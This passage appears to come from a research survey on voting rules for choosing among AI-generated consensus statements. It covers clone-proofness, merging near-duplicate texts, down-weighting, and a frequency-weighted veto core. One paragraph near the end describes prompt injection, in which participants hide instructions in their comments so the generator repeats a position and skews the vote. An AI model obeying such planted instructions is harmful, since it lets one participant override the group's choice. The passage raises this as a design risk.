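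The results from the other data sets are similar. For pairs of Scottish candidates with an α of up to 0.2, both removals were safe 94 per cent of the time under instant runoff and ranked pairs, and 84 per cent under plurality and Borda. These rates may be higher because the electorates are larger, so a few unusual ballots seldom decide a contest. In the figure skating competitions, all four rules scored 100 per cent on near-clones because most competitions had a clear winner.

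The weaker requirement was a poor measure of closeness. Under instant runoff, neither statement could be removed safely in 5 per cent of the pairs with an α of 0.4, but in only 3 per cent of the pairs that no voter ranked together. Delemazure explains that the most distant pairs often consist of a statement that everyone likes and one that everyone dislikes, and the disliked one can always be removed safely. Under the stricter requirement, success rates rose as α fell, as one would hope.

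All of these figures describe people's rankings of four finalists. They don't cover the simulated votes over 16 samples, where paraphrases are less likely to be ranked next to each other.

### Is clone-proofness too brittle to rely on?

Chooi and colleagues call clone-proofness "a brittle axiom that only applies to exact clones". They warn that similar statements with slightly different rankings can still have a large effect on the outcome, which can be unpredictable under Schulze. Their evidence is an example from *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (Pierczyński and Szufa, 2024) in which Alice and Adam belong to one party and Bob to another.

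| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | Adam | Alice | Bob |
| 5% | Alice | Bob | Adam |
| 43% | Bob | Alice | Adam |
| 6% | Bob | Adam | Alice |

Only the 5 per cent in the second row rank Bob between Adam and Alice. Without Adam, Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49. With all three in the race, Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46, Adam beats Alice by 52 to 48, and Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49. Schulze overrides the narrowest majority, Alice's over Bob, and elects Bob. Instant runoff also elects Bob, because Alice has the fewest first places and is eliminated first. Adam's entry has therefore made his own party lose under two clone-proof rules. A preliminary vote between Adam and Alice wouldn't have helped, since Adam would have won it and then lost to Bob.

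The same could happen to candidate statements if a generator wrote a moderate and a forceful version of one position. The criticism is correct about the guarantee, and Delemazure's theorem strengthens it by showing that no α above zero is small enough. The direction of the effect is also hard to foresee, whereas a designer who knows that plurality splits votes can at least anticipate the error. Adam's presence hurts his party, but in the 226-voter example the second text helps the position it expresses.

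But the criticism gives little reason to prefer another ranking rule, because the theorem covers every rule that follows the majority between two statements. This includes even rules that choose from the proportional veto core, the standard that Chooi and colleagues recommend. It lets a coalition block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the pool to that statement. Larger coalitions need a smaller share, and in a pool of two statements any majority can block the other side's choice. Chooi and colleagues don't claim that their standard is independent of clones, and they don't think it needs to be.

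Their example is also hard for any rule, because the three majorities form a cycle, so every possible winner loses to somebody, and Alice leads Bob by only two points. The example meets Delemazure's weaker requirement, since Bob still wins if Alice leaves. In the Habermas Machine's rankings, ranked pairs was sensitive to the removal of a losing statement in one group in 20, and plurality in about one in four. The formal guarantee can fairly be called "brittle", but the practical benefit declines gradually as statements become less alike.

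Two proposals try to go further. Delemazure suggests randomised rules under which removing a near-clone can change the winning probabilities only by an amount that depends on α. One such rule draws a voter at random and elects that voter's favourite. If x is removed, the voters who ranked it first now favour its near-clone y, unless they ranked another statement between the two, so the chance that x or y wins falls by at most α. However, this rule could elect a statement that only one voter likes, which makes it poorly suited to finding common ground.

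Pierczyński and Szufa instead give the rule a list of alliances as input. One of their rules scores each candidate by the lowest number of voters who prefer that candidate in any head-to-head contest with a non-ally. Alice scores 51, Bob 49 and Adam 46, so Alice and her alliance win. This avoids the impossibility because the rule only has to treat declared allies as related, and b can't be in separate alliances with a and c.

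Under this rule, adding an ally can never hurt the alliance but can help it. The alliance competes with its best score, so each new variant is another chance to find a text that does well against every opponent. Pierczyński and Szufa rule out this advantage only when no voter ranks an opponent between the new ally and an existing one. A generator that writes many near-clones of one position could still improve that position's chances. Someone would also have to decide which machine-written texts count as allies, since the rankings alone don't determine that.

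## What happens when duplicates are merged or down-weighted before the vote?

If a system could recognise exact clones and keep one text from each set, the number of copies would no longer affect the result under plurality, Borda or any other rule that treats all statements equally. But whether statements are clones depends on how people vote on them, and a program that merges texts before the vote can only compare the texts. The usual ways of doing this often mistake a reversed or altered statement for a repeat. If a merge removes a position from the pool this way, no voting rule can elect it.

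### What perfect merging would achieve

Of the 100 voters, 60 prefer the specific statement S and 40 prefer the vague statement V. Keeping one text per position leaves two options on the ballot, however many clones the generator writes, so S wins 60 to 40 under both plurality and Borda. In larger pools too, each voter ranks all members of a clone set either above or below any given text outside it, so the rankings of the remaining texts are the same whichever member is kept. Merging therefore removes both the penalty for copies under plurality and the reward for them under Borda, which *Obvious Independence of Clones* calls "clone-negative" and "clone-positive".

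Merging duplicates can make V win far less often. When the generator favoured neither position and voters treated copies as assumed earlier, V won in 23 per cent of pools of 16. After perfect merging, V would win only if the pool contained no version of S, which would happen in about one in 65,536 pools.

Merging also reduces how much voters have to read, which a clone-proof rule doesn't. Suppose a generator produces one position 60 per cent of the time, another 20 per cent and four others 5 per cent each. A pool of 64 samples would contain 5.9 of the six positions on average. Few people would rank 64 texts carefully, but after perfect merging they would have about six to read. Each 5 per cent position would have a 96 per cent chance of being on the merged ballot, compared with 26 per cent if voters read six unmerged samples.

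### Asking the generator for different positions

Fewer duplicates need merging if the generator repeats itself less. A system can show the generator its earlier statements and ask for a different one. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked well for several of the leading models they tested. They also tried rewording the prompt for each sample and adding a general instruction to give novel answers.

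In verbalized sampling, a single prompt asks the model for several different responses with a probability for each, and the program then draws from the list at random (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The list includes less likely answers that separate samples would seldom produce. For a ballot, it makes more sense to take each listed statement once, because repeated random draws would bring the duplicates back.

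The stated probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) uses simple questions to compare the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers. With up to 20 answers, the plain request covered 67 per cent of the possible answers for both Llama 8B and GPT-4o, while verbalized sampling covered 60 per cent for Llama 8B and 56 per cent for GPT-4o. Questions about public policy have no fixed list of answers, so these figures give only a rough idea of what either prompt would do for candidate statements.

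*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) draws on about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and concludes that models can write varied poems but avoid doing so. Their poems were nearly as varied as human writers' poems only when the prompts were especially rare or unusual, and the paper advises people who want diverse content to ask for unique content. That advice suits poems better than group statements, because asking for novelty works against asking for common ground. The most unusual statement about the voting age, for example, may be one that no member of the group would support.

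### Merging by embedding similarity

Even a well-prompted generator will produce some repeats. The simplest way to remove them is to compute an embedding for each text and treat two texts as duplicates if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes such a filter with a threshold of 0.95. Frias (2026) tested this filter in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* on pairs of texts about the same matter, some of which reached opposite decisions. The filter dropped the disagreeing text between 20 and 90 per cent of the time.

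A reversed statement can easily score higher than a faithful rewrite on cosine similarity to the original, because cosine similarity largely follows wording. Writers usually change only a word or two to reverse a statement, but replace nearly all the words to restate it in fresh language. Frias measured the overlap between two texts as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. A typical reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and a faithful full rewrite had about 0.06.

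Frias also audited a tool that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing and raises an alarm if the similarity score falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 changes of meaning, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which scored 0.96. It also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so its threshold was too low, but even a threshold tuned on the test data would have done little better than guessing. The scores were least reliable for changed quantities and for obligations weakened from "must" to "should". A program that merges candidate statements would encounter the same kinds of change whenever two statements differ only in the voting age they name, or in whether they say 16-year-olds "should" or "could" have the vote.

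Other work also finds that embedding models can fail to separate a statement from its negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants and a copy with the words "very well" added had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two raised the score to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embedding models failed a simple test that required them to score a paraphrase well above a negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to how these models learn a word's meaning from the words around it. Further training on examples of negation and hedging improved one model's results on negation benchmarks.

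Embeddings do contain some of the information needed to tell paraphrases from reversals. When Frias compared paraphrases and reversals with the same word overlap, the two best models gave a random paraphrase a higher score than a random reversal 79 to 90 per cent of the time. But the best threshold for texts with many words in common typically differed by about 0.26 from the best one for texts with few, so no single fixed threshold suits both. Using one of these better models in the audited tool didn't help either. The study had only ten pairs in each condition and one annotator, so the exact rates may not carry over to other texts. The mechanism probably does, because it depends on how people reverse and restate sentences.

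### Merging by entailment

A stricter test is whether two statements entail each other. One statement entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Votes at 16 in all elections" entails "votes at 16 in local elections", but not the reverse, so this test keeps the two apart. Semantic entropy, a 2023 method for detecting unreliable answers, relies on this test. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that entail each other and measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

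Newer systems often have a language model do the grouping. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a model to group answers that entail each other and to ignore signs of uncertainty, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with "Paris is the capital of France". This is sensible for factual questions. With candidate statements, the same instruction might merge two that differ only in "should" and "could", although a voter may accept one and reject the other.

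Error rates depend on the judge and the material. *Functional Entropy* (2026) covers program code, where researchers can run two answers to test whether they are equivalent. Smaller models trained to judge entailment put nearly all the answers into one group. A large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rarely merged code that behaved differently, and its groups were more than 93 per cent pure. The check couldn't detect the opposite error of separating equivalent answers.

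Researchers can't test a political statement by running it, so they have to compare a program's judgements about duplicates with people's. Zhang and colleagues' classifier reached 79 per cent agreement, and *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports 78 per cent for a retrained version and lower agreement for GPT-4o and o1-mini, two general-purpose models. Newer models may do better. At 79 per cent, a program that compared all 120 pairs in a pool of 16 statements would misjudge about 25 of them.

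A classifier that does well on one set of texts can also fail on another. In Frias's study, an entailment model scored faithful rewrites better than altered ones 83 per cent of the time on the first set, but 53 per cent on texts from a separate writing session, where chance would give 50. Every deliberation session brings new topics and wording, so a system's designers would need to test the merging on questions they hadn't used to tune it.

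### Chains and thresholds

Similarity doesn't pass reliably along a chain. If A resembles B and B resembles C, a program that links every similar pair will put A and C in one group even if they have little in common. Cosine similarity makes the possible drift easy to calculate, because it is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If two neighbouring pairs each have similarity s, the ends of the chain can have a similarity as low as

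2s² − 1.

If two statements each have a cosine similarity of 0.95 to a third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 0.81. With a threshold of 0.85, it can be as low as 0.45. In a chain of four links at 0.95, the similarity between the first and last statements can fall to 0.30.

Merging by mutual entailment avoids chains of non-equivalent statements in principle, because if A and B entail each other and so do B and C, then A and C must as well. But a model's judgements of entailment may not be consistent in this way, so chains can still form.

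Zhang and colleagues' program compares each new text with one randomly chosen member of each existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. They designed it to count different answers, and for that purpose an occasional misplaced text matters little. On a ballot, the order of the texts could decide the winner. Suppose a pool contains four statements on the voting age, with these first choices among 100 voters:

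- All: votes at 16 in all elections (25 voters)
- Local: votes at 16 in local elections (20 voters)
- Trial: a two-year trial of votes at 16 in local elections (15 voters)
- No change: the voting age stays at 18 (40 voters)

The program matches Local with both All and Trial, but not All with Trial. This example assumes that the 60 supporters of reform prefer every reform to no change and vote for the text that represents their favourite. If the generator wrote All first, then Trial, then Local, the program would put Local with All. Under plurality, that group would get 45 votes, no change 40 and Trial 15, so reform would win. If Trial came before All, Local would join Trial instead. That group would get 35 votes, All 25 and no change 40, so no change would win.

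If a new text had to match every member of a group to join it, All and Trial would stay apart, but the program would still have to place Local with one or the other. Instant runoff avoids the problem in this example because reform beats no change 60 to 40 after the smaller reform group drops out. Merging therefore works better alongside a clone-proof rule than in place of one.

The threshold affects how many positions voters can choose from. With a clone-proof rule, a paraphrase that the program misses mainly gives voters more to read, at least if they treat it as an exact clone, but a wrong merge can remove a position altogether.

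Wrong merges are also more likely to eliminate rare positions. A position with only one copy disappears if the program puts it in the wrong group and another text represents that group, whereas a position with ten copies survives the loss of one. If the program wrongly matches two different texts 5 per cent of the time, independently for each comparison, a unique text that it checks against eight groups has a 34 per cent chance of joining one of them. A high threshold would reduce this risk, although the reversals that scored 0.96 and 0.98 would pass almost any threshold. A system could also list the merged texts under their representative and let any member put one back on the ballot. This would take a little reading time but would expose mistakes that the program can't detect.

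### Who chooses the representative?

With exact clones, the choice of representative affects only the wording, but that can still matter to the group. In the 12-voter example from Berker and colleagues, nine voters prefer one clone to the other, and a program that doesn't use their votes could easily keep the less popular one.

An organiser who merges two near-clone statements can decide which position wins by choosing the text. In the example with Adam, Alice and Bob, the party beats Bob if it keeps only Alice and loses to him if it keeps only Adam.

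No simple method of choosing which text to keep avoids this. Keeping the earliest text leaves the choice to chance. Keeping the text with the highest predicted approval makes the result depend on the reward model, which may underrate some positions. The generator could write a new text that combines the group, but voters might not rank it where they would have ranked the originals. Even a vote within the group would have chosen Adam, who would then have lost.

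All of this assumes that voters treat the merged texts as interchangeable. A designer can test this by leaving some suspected duplicates unmerged in a sample of sessions and calculating Delemazure's α, the share of voters who separate the two. If α for these pairs is close to the average for all pairs in a pool of that size, the program is merging statements that voters treat as different.

### Finding clones in the votes

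A system can also use the ballots to identify clones. It then doesn't have to guess which statements mean the same thing, but people have to rank the full pool first, so they don't save any reading. In a simulated vote, a reward model supplies the rankings, so the extra ballots require no work from the members.

Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) prove in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences* that if two sets of exact clones overlap, their union and intersection are also clone sets. All the clone sets of a profile can therefore be arranged in a tree. The statements are the leaves, and each branching point groups statements that every voter ranks together.

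At some branching points, a statement could be grouped with either of its neighbors. Suppose 60 voters rank S, V, B and 40 rank B, V, S, where B keeps the voting age at 18. V is a clone of both S and B, so the rankings alone don't determine which of the two it should join. Berker and colleagues' conversion turns any rule that treats statements equally into a composition-consistent one. It handles such a line by running the rule on the first two members of the majority's order. If the first wins, the procedure continues with the first member of the line, and if the second wins, it continues with the last.

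Here S beats V by 60 to 40, so S wins. If the generator writes V twice and all voters prefer the same version, ordinary Borda elects that version by 200 points to 180. Converted Borda treats the two versions as one branch and still elects S.

The conversion can also improve a rule that is already clone-proof. In the simplified Burlington election, the Progressive and the Democrat are clones, and instant runoff elects the Progressive, the less popular of the two. The converted rule first compares the pair with the Republican, and the pair wins by 63 to 37. It then compares the two clones with each other, and the Democrat wins by 66 to 34.

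The converted rule still uses the votes to choose among the members of the winning branch, so nobody has to pick a representative in advance. The rule therefore does no harm if the clones turn out to differ in content, as the two Burlington candidates do. Deleting one of them before the vote could have removed the Democrat.

The conversion's main limitation is that it leaves a rule unchanged when the profile has no clone sets other than single statements and the whole pool. Berker and colleagues expect clone sets to be rare in political elections but easy to produce when the candidates are AI outputs. Even among AI outputs, exact clones become rare as the number of voters grows. If each voter independently ranks two paraphrases next to each other with probability 0.95, all voters do so 77 per cent of the time in a group of five, but only 8 per cent in a group of 50.

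Larger groups therefore need a looser definition of clones. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) compares three looser definitions with exact clones and studies how hard it is to sort a whole pool into groups of limited size.

| Type of clone | Condition on the rankings | Sorting the whole pool into groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every voter ranks the group's members consecutively | Fast |
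| Approximate | Every voter ranks at most q outsiders among the group's members | Fast for pairs, hard if groups can have three members |
| Independent | At least w voters rank the group's members consecutively, and these can be different voters for each group | Fast for pairs, hard if groups can have three members |
| Subelection | The same w voters rank the members of every group consecutively | Hard even for pairs |

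"Hard" here means NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large pool. A pool of 16 has only 65,536 subsets, so a computer can check them all. Faliszewski and colleagues also give a method that finds one approximate clone group quickly when q is small. Speed could become a problem on a platform with hundreds of statements.

Deciding how much tolerance to allow is a harder question for a small group. Someone has to choose q or w, much as someone has to choose a similarity threshold. Near-clones can also form chains, because one statement may sit next to two opposing statements in most rankings.

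### Weighting instead of deleting

The last method keeps every text but gives similar texts less influence. Procaccia and colleagues apply it to scores fitted from pairwise comparisons. They represent each text as a point in a space of possible texts, such as its embedding, and define the weight of a text y as

w(y) = the share of the space that lies closer to y than to any other text in the pool.

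The weights add up to 1, and points at equal distances are divided equally. If p(x, y) is the share of comparisons in which x beats y, the weighted fit finds the scores r that minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log[exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²,

where the first sum covers all pairs, the second covers all texts, and λ sets the penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues show that the fit ranks texts by their weighted win rate,

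Σ w(y) p(x, y), summed over every text y in the pool,

where a comparison of a text with itself counts as half a win. The ordinary fit ranks them by the unweighted average.

The researchers illustrate the weights with a square that has texts at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a fourth text close to the third, the combined weight of the two is 0.42, only slightly more than the third had alone. The fourth text gets 0.395 of this and the third keeps 0.025, because the fourth is closer to the empty part of the square. A text's weight therefore reflects its position among the other texts, not how many people support it.

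The guarantee is that adding a text close enough to an existing one changes every score by an arbitrarily small amount, and that the new text receives almost the same score as its neighbour. This mainly assumes that the recorded shares match those of the whole population, and that each person's ratings change only gradually with distance in the space. Two statements that differ by one negation can break the second assumption, since an embedding may put them almost in the same place while voters hold opposite views of them. Even then, weighting would do less harm than merging, because both statements would remain in the pool.

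Down-weighting can also fail when voters strongly agree about which paraphrase is better. Suppose S has a weight of 0.5 and two versions of V have 0.25 each. If voters are evenly divided between V1 and V2, the weighted win rates are 0.55 for S and 0.45 for each version of V, the same as with one version. But if everyone prefers V1 to V2, V1's rate rises to 0.575 and it overtakes S. V1 overtakes S when more than 90 per cent of voters prefer it to V2, compared with 80 per cent without weights. If a reward model gave one phrasing a slightly higher score for every member, and the system turned those scores into strict rankings, support for that phrasing could exceed either threshold.

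Procaccia and colleagues used descriptions of Paris to show what the weights can correct. They created two sets of 1,000 comparisons. The first had descriptions about romance, art and food, and the second added descriptions about restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. Of the simulated annotators, 40 per cent ranked romance first, art second and food third, 30 per cent ranked food first, romance second and art third, and 30 per cent ranked art first, food second and romance third.

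If annotators always followed these preferences, romance would beat art by 70 to 30, art would beat food by 70 to 30, and food would beat romance by 60 to 40. The shares of wins add up to 1.1 for romance, 1.0 for art and 0.9 for food. A second food text adds 0.7 to art's total but only 0.4 to romance's, so art leads by 1.7 to 1.5. This crowding effect probably explains why the ordinary fit switched from romance to art. Halving the weight of each food text would restore the original order. The researchers' weighted fit, which kept the averages roughly stable, used weights calculated from embeddings.

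The method doesn't need a similarity threshold, but it does require defining the space of possible texts. The researchers first used a high-dimensional cube, which they acknowledge may include many points that don't correspond to a reasonable answer. They then tried a space closer to the observed texts, and romance stayed first with or without the duplicates. They estimated the weights from 100,000 random points in each space.

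Their theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of texts, but each description in the test appeared in only one comparison. They suggest grouping similar texts first so that each group has enough comparisons. This would again depend on a program to group the texts, although all of them could remain available to the voters.

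## Should a position that is generated more often count for more?

Clone-proof rules, merging and down-weighting are all based on the assumption that the number of copies of a position should have little or no effect on whether it wins. Chooi and colleagues argue instead that how often the generator writes a position should help determine how many voters it takes to block the alternatives.

### A case for counting the copies

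Suppose 99 per cent of the statements a generator writes are neutral summaries of a group's views and 1 per cent insult a minority, so a pool of 100 samples contains 99 neutral statements and one insult. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and 51 of 100 prefer the insult, a clone-proof majority rule such as Schulze elects the insult, because 99 neutral copies count for no more than one. Chooi and colleagues think the copies should count here, since the insult's rarity reflects its "fringe nature".

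This example is an objection to majority rule as much as to clone-proofness. Plurality isn't clone-proof, but it also elects the insult, because the insult has 51 first places and no neutral statement can have more than 49. Minimax and Copeland elect the insult too, because it is the Condorcet winner. The veto rule elects a neutral statement, since the insult gets 49 vetoes and the other 51 are spread over 99 texts. Borda may also elect a neutral statement if voters broadly agree on which one is best.

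Chooi and colleagues make that broader objection too. They say that Schulze readily overrides a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, which makes it a poor way to find common ground. The Habermas Machine's builders did find that minorities influenced the results. They used embeddings to predict each winning statement as a mixture of the members' opinions, and minority opinions had a non-negligible weight. Chooi and colleagues reply that this weight is an average over many groups and doesn't protect the minority in any particular group.

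### The proportional veto core

As an alternative, Chooi and colleagues adapt the proportional veto core, a standard that Hervé Moulin proposed in 1981. In Moulin's version, a group of 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of other statements to it and that set makes up more than 70 per cent of the pool. Chooi and colleagues replace the set's share of the pool with the probability that the generator writes a statement from the set.

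Let G be a group of voters, n the total number of voters, and μ(K) the probability that a new sample belongs to a set of statements K. The group blocks statement a if every member prefers every statement in K to a, and

μ(K) > 1 − |G|/n + ε.

The core contains every statement that no group can block. A higher tolerance ε makes blocking harder, so more statements stay in the core. If there are infinitely many possible statements, the core can be empty when ε = 0. For example, everyone might prefer each statement in an endless series to the one before, while the generator writes each half as often as the one before. All the voters together could then block every statement in the series. When ε is above zero, the core is never empty, and the generator writes a statement from it with a probability of at least ε.

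We can apply the definition to the insult, setting ε = 0 and treating the neutral statements as one block. We calculated the figures in the table from the definition; Chooi and colleagues do not report them.

| Pool | Can the 49% block the insult? | Can the 51% block the neutral position? | Position left in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 neutral texts, one insult | Yes, 0.99 > 0.51 | No, 0.01 < 0.49 | Neutral |
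| One neutral text, one insult, equal weights | No, 0.50 < 0.51 | Yes, 0.50 > 0.49 | Insult |

Merging the duplicates reverses the result. A system that used this standard to protect minorities could therefore undo the protection by merging duplicates first.

With only two positions, the supporters of one can block the other when their share of the voters plus their position's share of the samples exceeds 1. In the electorate where 60 voters prefer the specific statement S and 40 prefer the vague statement V, S therefore wins only if it makes up more than 40 per cent of the samples. The same condition holds under Borda when all voters agree on the best copy of each position. It looked like a distortion of the vote there, but on Chooi and colleagues' view it could be a legitimate use of the frequencies. The disagreement is about whether those frequencies should affect the result at all.

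### Finding a statement in the core

The core is defined by the generator's probabilities and the preferences of a possibly very large population, neither of which a system knows in advance. Chooi and colleagues estimate both with a simple procedure:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the generator.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove that voter's least favourite remaining statement.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement is left.

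The winner, the last statement left, is always in the core of the sampled statements and voters. Suppose some of the sampled voters all preferred the statements in a set K to the winner. Each of them removed a different statement that they liked less than the winner, so none of the removed statements belongs to K. K therefore has too few statements to satisfy the blocking condition.

In the pool with 99 neutral statements, the procedure removes the insult as soon as it picks one of the 49 voters who dislike it. The insult could win only if all 99 random picks came from the other 51 voters, which is practically impossible. In the merged pool, the procedure picks only one voter, so the insult wins 51 per cent of the time.

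To ensure that the winner is in the core of the whole population with probability 1 − δ, the procedure draws

τ = (8/ε²) log[(32/(ε²δ)) log(32/(ε²δ))]

statements and asks τ − 1 voters for their least favourite. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, τ is about 48,000. If voters compare only two statements at a time, the simplest version needs more than a billion comparisons. The number doesn't grow with the population, but people could not do this work themselves, so a model would have to predict their answers. A pool of 16 comes with no useful guarantee about the wider range of statements.

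Chooi and colleagues also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer than roughly log(1/δ)/ε² samples. Their proof uses two statements and an evenly divided electorate. If the generator writes one statement slightly more than half the time, by a margin just above ε, only that statement is in the core, so the generator's probabilities alone determine the winner. A method must then work out which statement is more likely, which is like estimating the bias of a coin. A second proof makes the statements equally likely but has slightly more voters prefer one of them, and it gives the same lower limit on the number of questions to voters.

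Producing a good statement is much easier than identifying one. When ε is 5 per cent, about 60 samples will include a statement from the core with 95 per cent probability, but sampling alone wouldn't show which of the 60 it was.

### How did the voting rules score?

The researchers tested several rules on simulated people. For each of six political topics, they took 100 personas from a set based on US census data and asked GPT-5 mini to write, from each persona's perspective, one statement that would bridge different views. The same model then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would, choosing ten favourites and ten least favourites at a time. When asked for a complete ranking in one step, the model often gave very different personas almost the same ranking.

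Each rule chose from 20 random statements using the rankings of 20 random voters. The researchers then calculated the winner's critical ε (lower is better), which is the smallest tolerance at which it belongs to the core of the full 100 statements and 100 voters. They used veto by consumption to represent their own approach, an existing rule that also always selects from the core of the sampled pool.

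| Method | Mean critical ε, abortion | Means for the other five topics | Runs with a winner fully in the core, by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.001 | 0.000–0.001 | 92–100% |
| Borda | 0.008 | 0.001–0.003 | 83–98% |
| Schulze | 0.011 | 0.003–0.004 | 75–88% |
| Instant runoff | 0.020 | 0.005–0.023 | 43–75% |
| Plurality | 0.087 | 0.013–0.046 | 23–63% |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.007–0.011 | 58–74% |

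Plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. Schulze did slightly worse than veto by consumption. With 100 voters, a critical ε of 0.011 corresponds to ignoring about one voter in each blocking group. The researchers report that the standard rules came in the same order on real rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine.

A language model that wrote a new statement after reading the 20 sampled statements and the rankings had means between 0.003 and 0.010, and did better than Schulze on two of the six topics. It did worse when given only the topic, with means between 0.005 and 0.020.

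These scores measure how closely each rule follows the veto core, so a rule that selects from the core has a built-in advantage. They can't show that the core is the right standard. The experiment also didn't test whether frequency should count, because it gave equal weight to 100 statements that each came from a different simulated voter. Researchers could test this by varying how often the generator writes each position, keeping the voters the same, and asking them whether they accept the results.

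### What does frequency measure?

How often a model generates a position may carry some information. A model that has learned from a great deal of human writing may rarely offer an insult as common ground because people rarely do. But it may also rarely write a useful proposal because the proposal is unusual. If a position appears in 5 per cent of samples, any group with more than 5 per cent of the voters can block it by ranking it last, whether it is a useful proposal or an insult.

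How often a model writes a position also depends on its instructions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examines a pro-life bias in contextual claims written by Grok, xAI's language model. The researchers compared Grok's claims with and without each guideline in its instructions. Only one guideline significantly increased the measured bias in both supporting and opposing claims. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. Contextual claims aren't group statements, but a generator of group statements also follows instructions that somebody writes. If a similar line changed how often it wrote each position, it would change the voters' veto power too.

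Chooi and colleagues' results suggest that a model's default answers can suit some groups better than others. When GPT-5 mini was told only that the topic was abortion, its statements had a mean critical ε of 0.28 for conservative personas and 0.02 for progressive ones. There were smaller gaps in the same direction on policing and the environment, little difference on the Electoral College and trust in elections, and a slight gap the other way on healthcare. If such a model also supplied the weights, the statements conservatives prefer might make up a smaller share of its output than the share they would have to agree on.

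Three of the five researchers had earlier argued for reducing the influence of near-duplicates in training data. In that work, Procaccia and colleagues wrote that a near-duplicate adds little new information about people's preferences, and that a method insensitive to duplicates is harder to manipulate. The two arguments are compatible if the generator's frequencies are a way of dividing influence among people rather than evidence of what they want. Chooi and colleagues do describe the distribution as a "yardstick" for the influence each group deserves. Voters would then need a reason to accept that yardstick beyond the fact that a model writes one position more often.

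The researchers accept part of this point, saying that the distribution must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model without later training, which may be more politically moderate, or one fine-tuned for the purpose. This condition is demanding because people can read 16 statements and object to one, but they can't easily see whether a position should have appeared seven times or six, a difference that decides the winner in the 60/40 electorate.

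### Control of the generator

Organisers have long been able to influence votes by choosing the options. *Propose or Vote* (2025) notes that the result of a series of majority votes depends heavily on which alternatives are put to a vote and in what order, so strategic agenda setters can steer the outcome. A language model can reduce the organisers' power because participants no longer have to choose from a fixed list. But *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* warns that the model can gain "a new form of agenda control", because nobody can readily see which trade-offs it makes or which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. Biases already in the pool of statements can go unnoticed in a later vote.

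Under a clone-proof rule, an organiser can influence the result mainly through which positions appear and how the generator words them. Under the veto core, how often each position appears also matters, so an organiser could change the winner by adjusting the prompt, even if every position stayed in the pool.

The veto core protects a small group from an insult that is rarely generated, but it can also let a small group impose one that is generated often. Suppose a badly chosen generator writes the insult 99 times and the neutral statement once, and only two of 100 voters prefer the insult. Those two can block the neutral statement, because 0.99 is greater than 0.98. The other 98 can't block the insult, because 0.01 is less than 0.02. The neutral statement would win under any clone-proof rule that follows the majority between two statements.

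Participants might exploit this too. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), which uses language models to write sets of statements that represent a population, warns that feeding people's comments directly into a model allows prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in an ordinary-looking comment. Under a veto core weighted by frequency, such an attack would only have to make the model repeat a position already in the pool.

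### Taking the weights from the voters

The weights can come from somewhere other than the generator. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) studies a general version in which voters and candidates can have any weights, as long as each group's weights add up to 1. Candidates can have equal weights, as in Moulin's version, or weights based on how voters rank them.

If each statement's weight is its share of first places, the insult has a weight of 0.51 and the neutral statements together have 0.49, whether there are 99 of them or one. The 51 per cent can block every neutral statement, so the insult wins. The number of copies no longer affects the choice between these two positions, but the majority again decides the outcome. The 49 per cent won under the original weights only because the generator produced their position more often.

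*k-Approval Veto* (2025) bases the weights on how many voters rank a statement among their top k. Even with k = 2, copies affect the result again. In the merged pool, both statements are in everyone's top two, so each weighs 0.50 and the insult wins. In the pool of 100, the insult has 51 of the 200 top-two places, so it weighs 0.255. The neutral statements together weigh 0.745, enough for the 49 per cent to block the insult.

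Rossi describes the choice of k as a trade-off between majority power and minority protection. One drawback of equal weights is a weaker guarantee in a model where voters and candidates have locations in a space and each voter prefers nearer candidates. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from the voters to the best candidate's. Selecting from the core with first-place weights guarantees a distortion of at most 3, the lowest any deterministic rule can guarantee. With equal weights and m candidates, the limit is 2m − 1, which is 31 for 16 candidates.

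A pool of duplicates is enough to reach that limit. Suppose 15 of the 16 texts are copies of position X and one states position Y, at a distance of 1 from X. Fifteen of the 16 voters are at Y, and the last is halfway between X and Y and ranks X first. The 15 voters can't block the best copy of X, because the weight of Y is exactly 1/16 and blocking requires more than that. X's total distance from the voters is 15.5 and Y's is 0.5, a ratio of 31.

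First-place weights have a different drawback for paraphrases. Rossi notes that the resulting core can include a candidate that every voter ranks below another one, so a clumsy wording could tie with a better version of the same statement. Adding a small amount to every weight removes such candidates, and Rossi shows how to keep that amount small enough that the distortion guarantee still holds.

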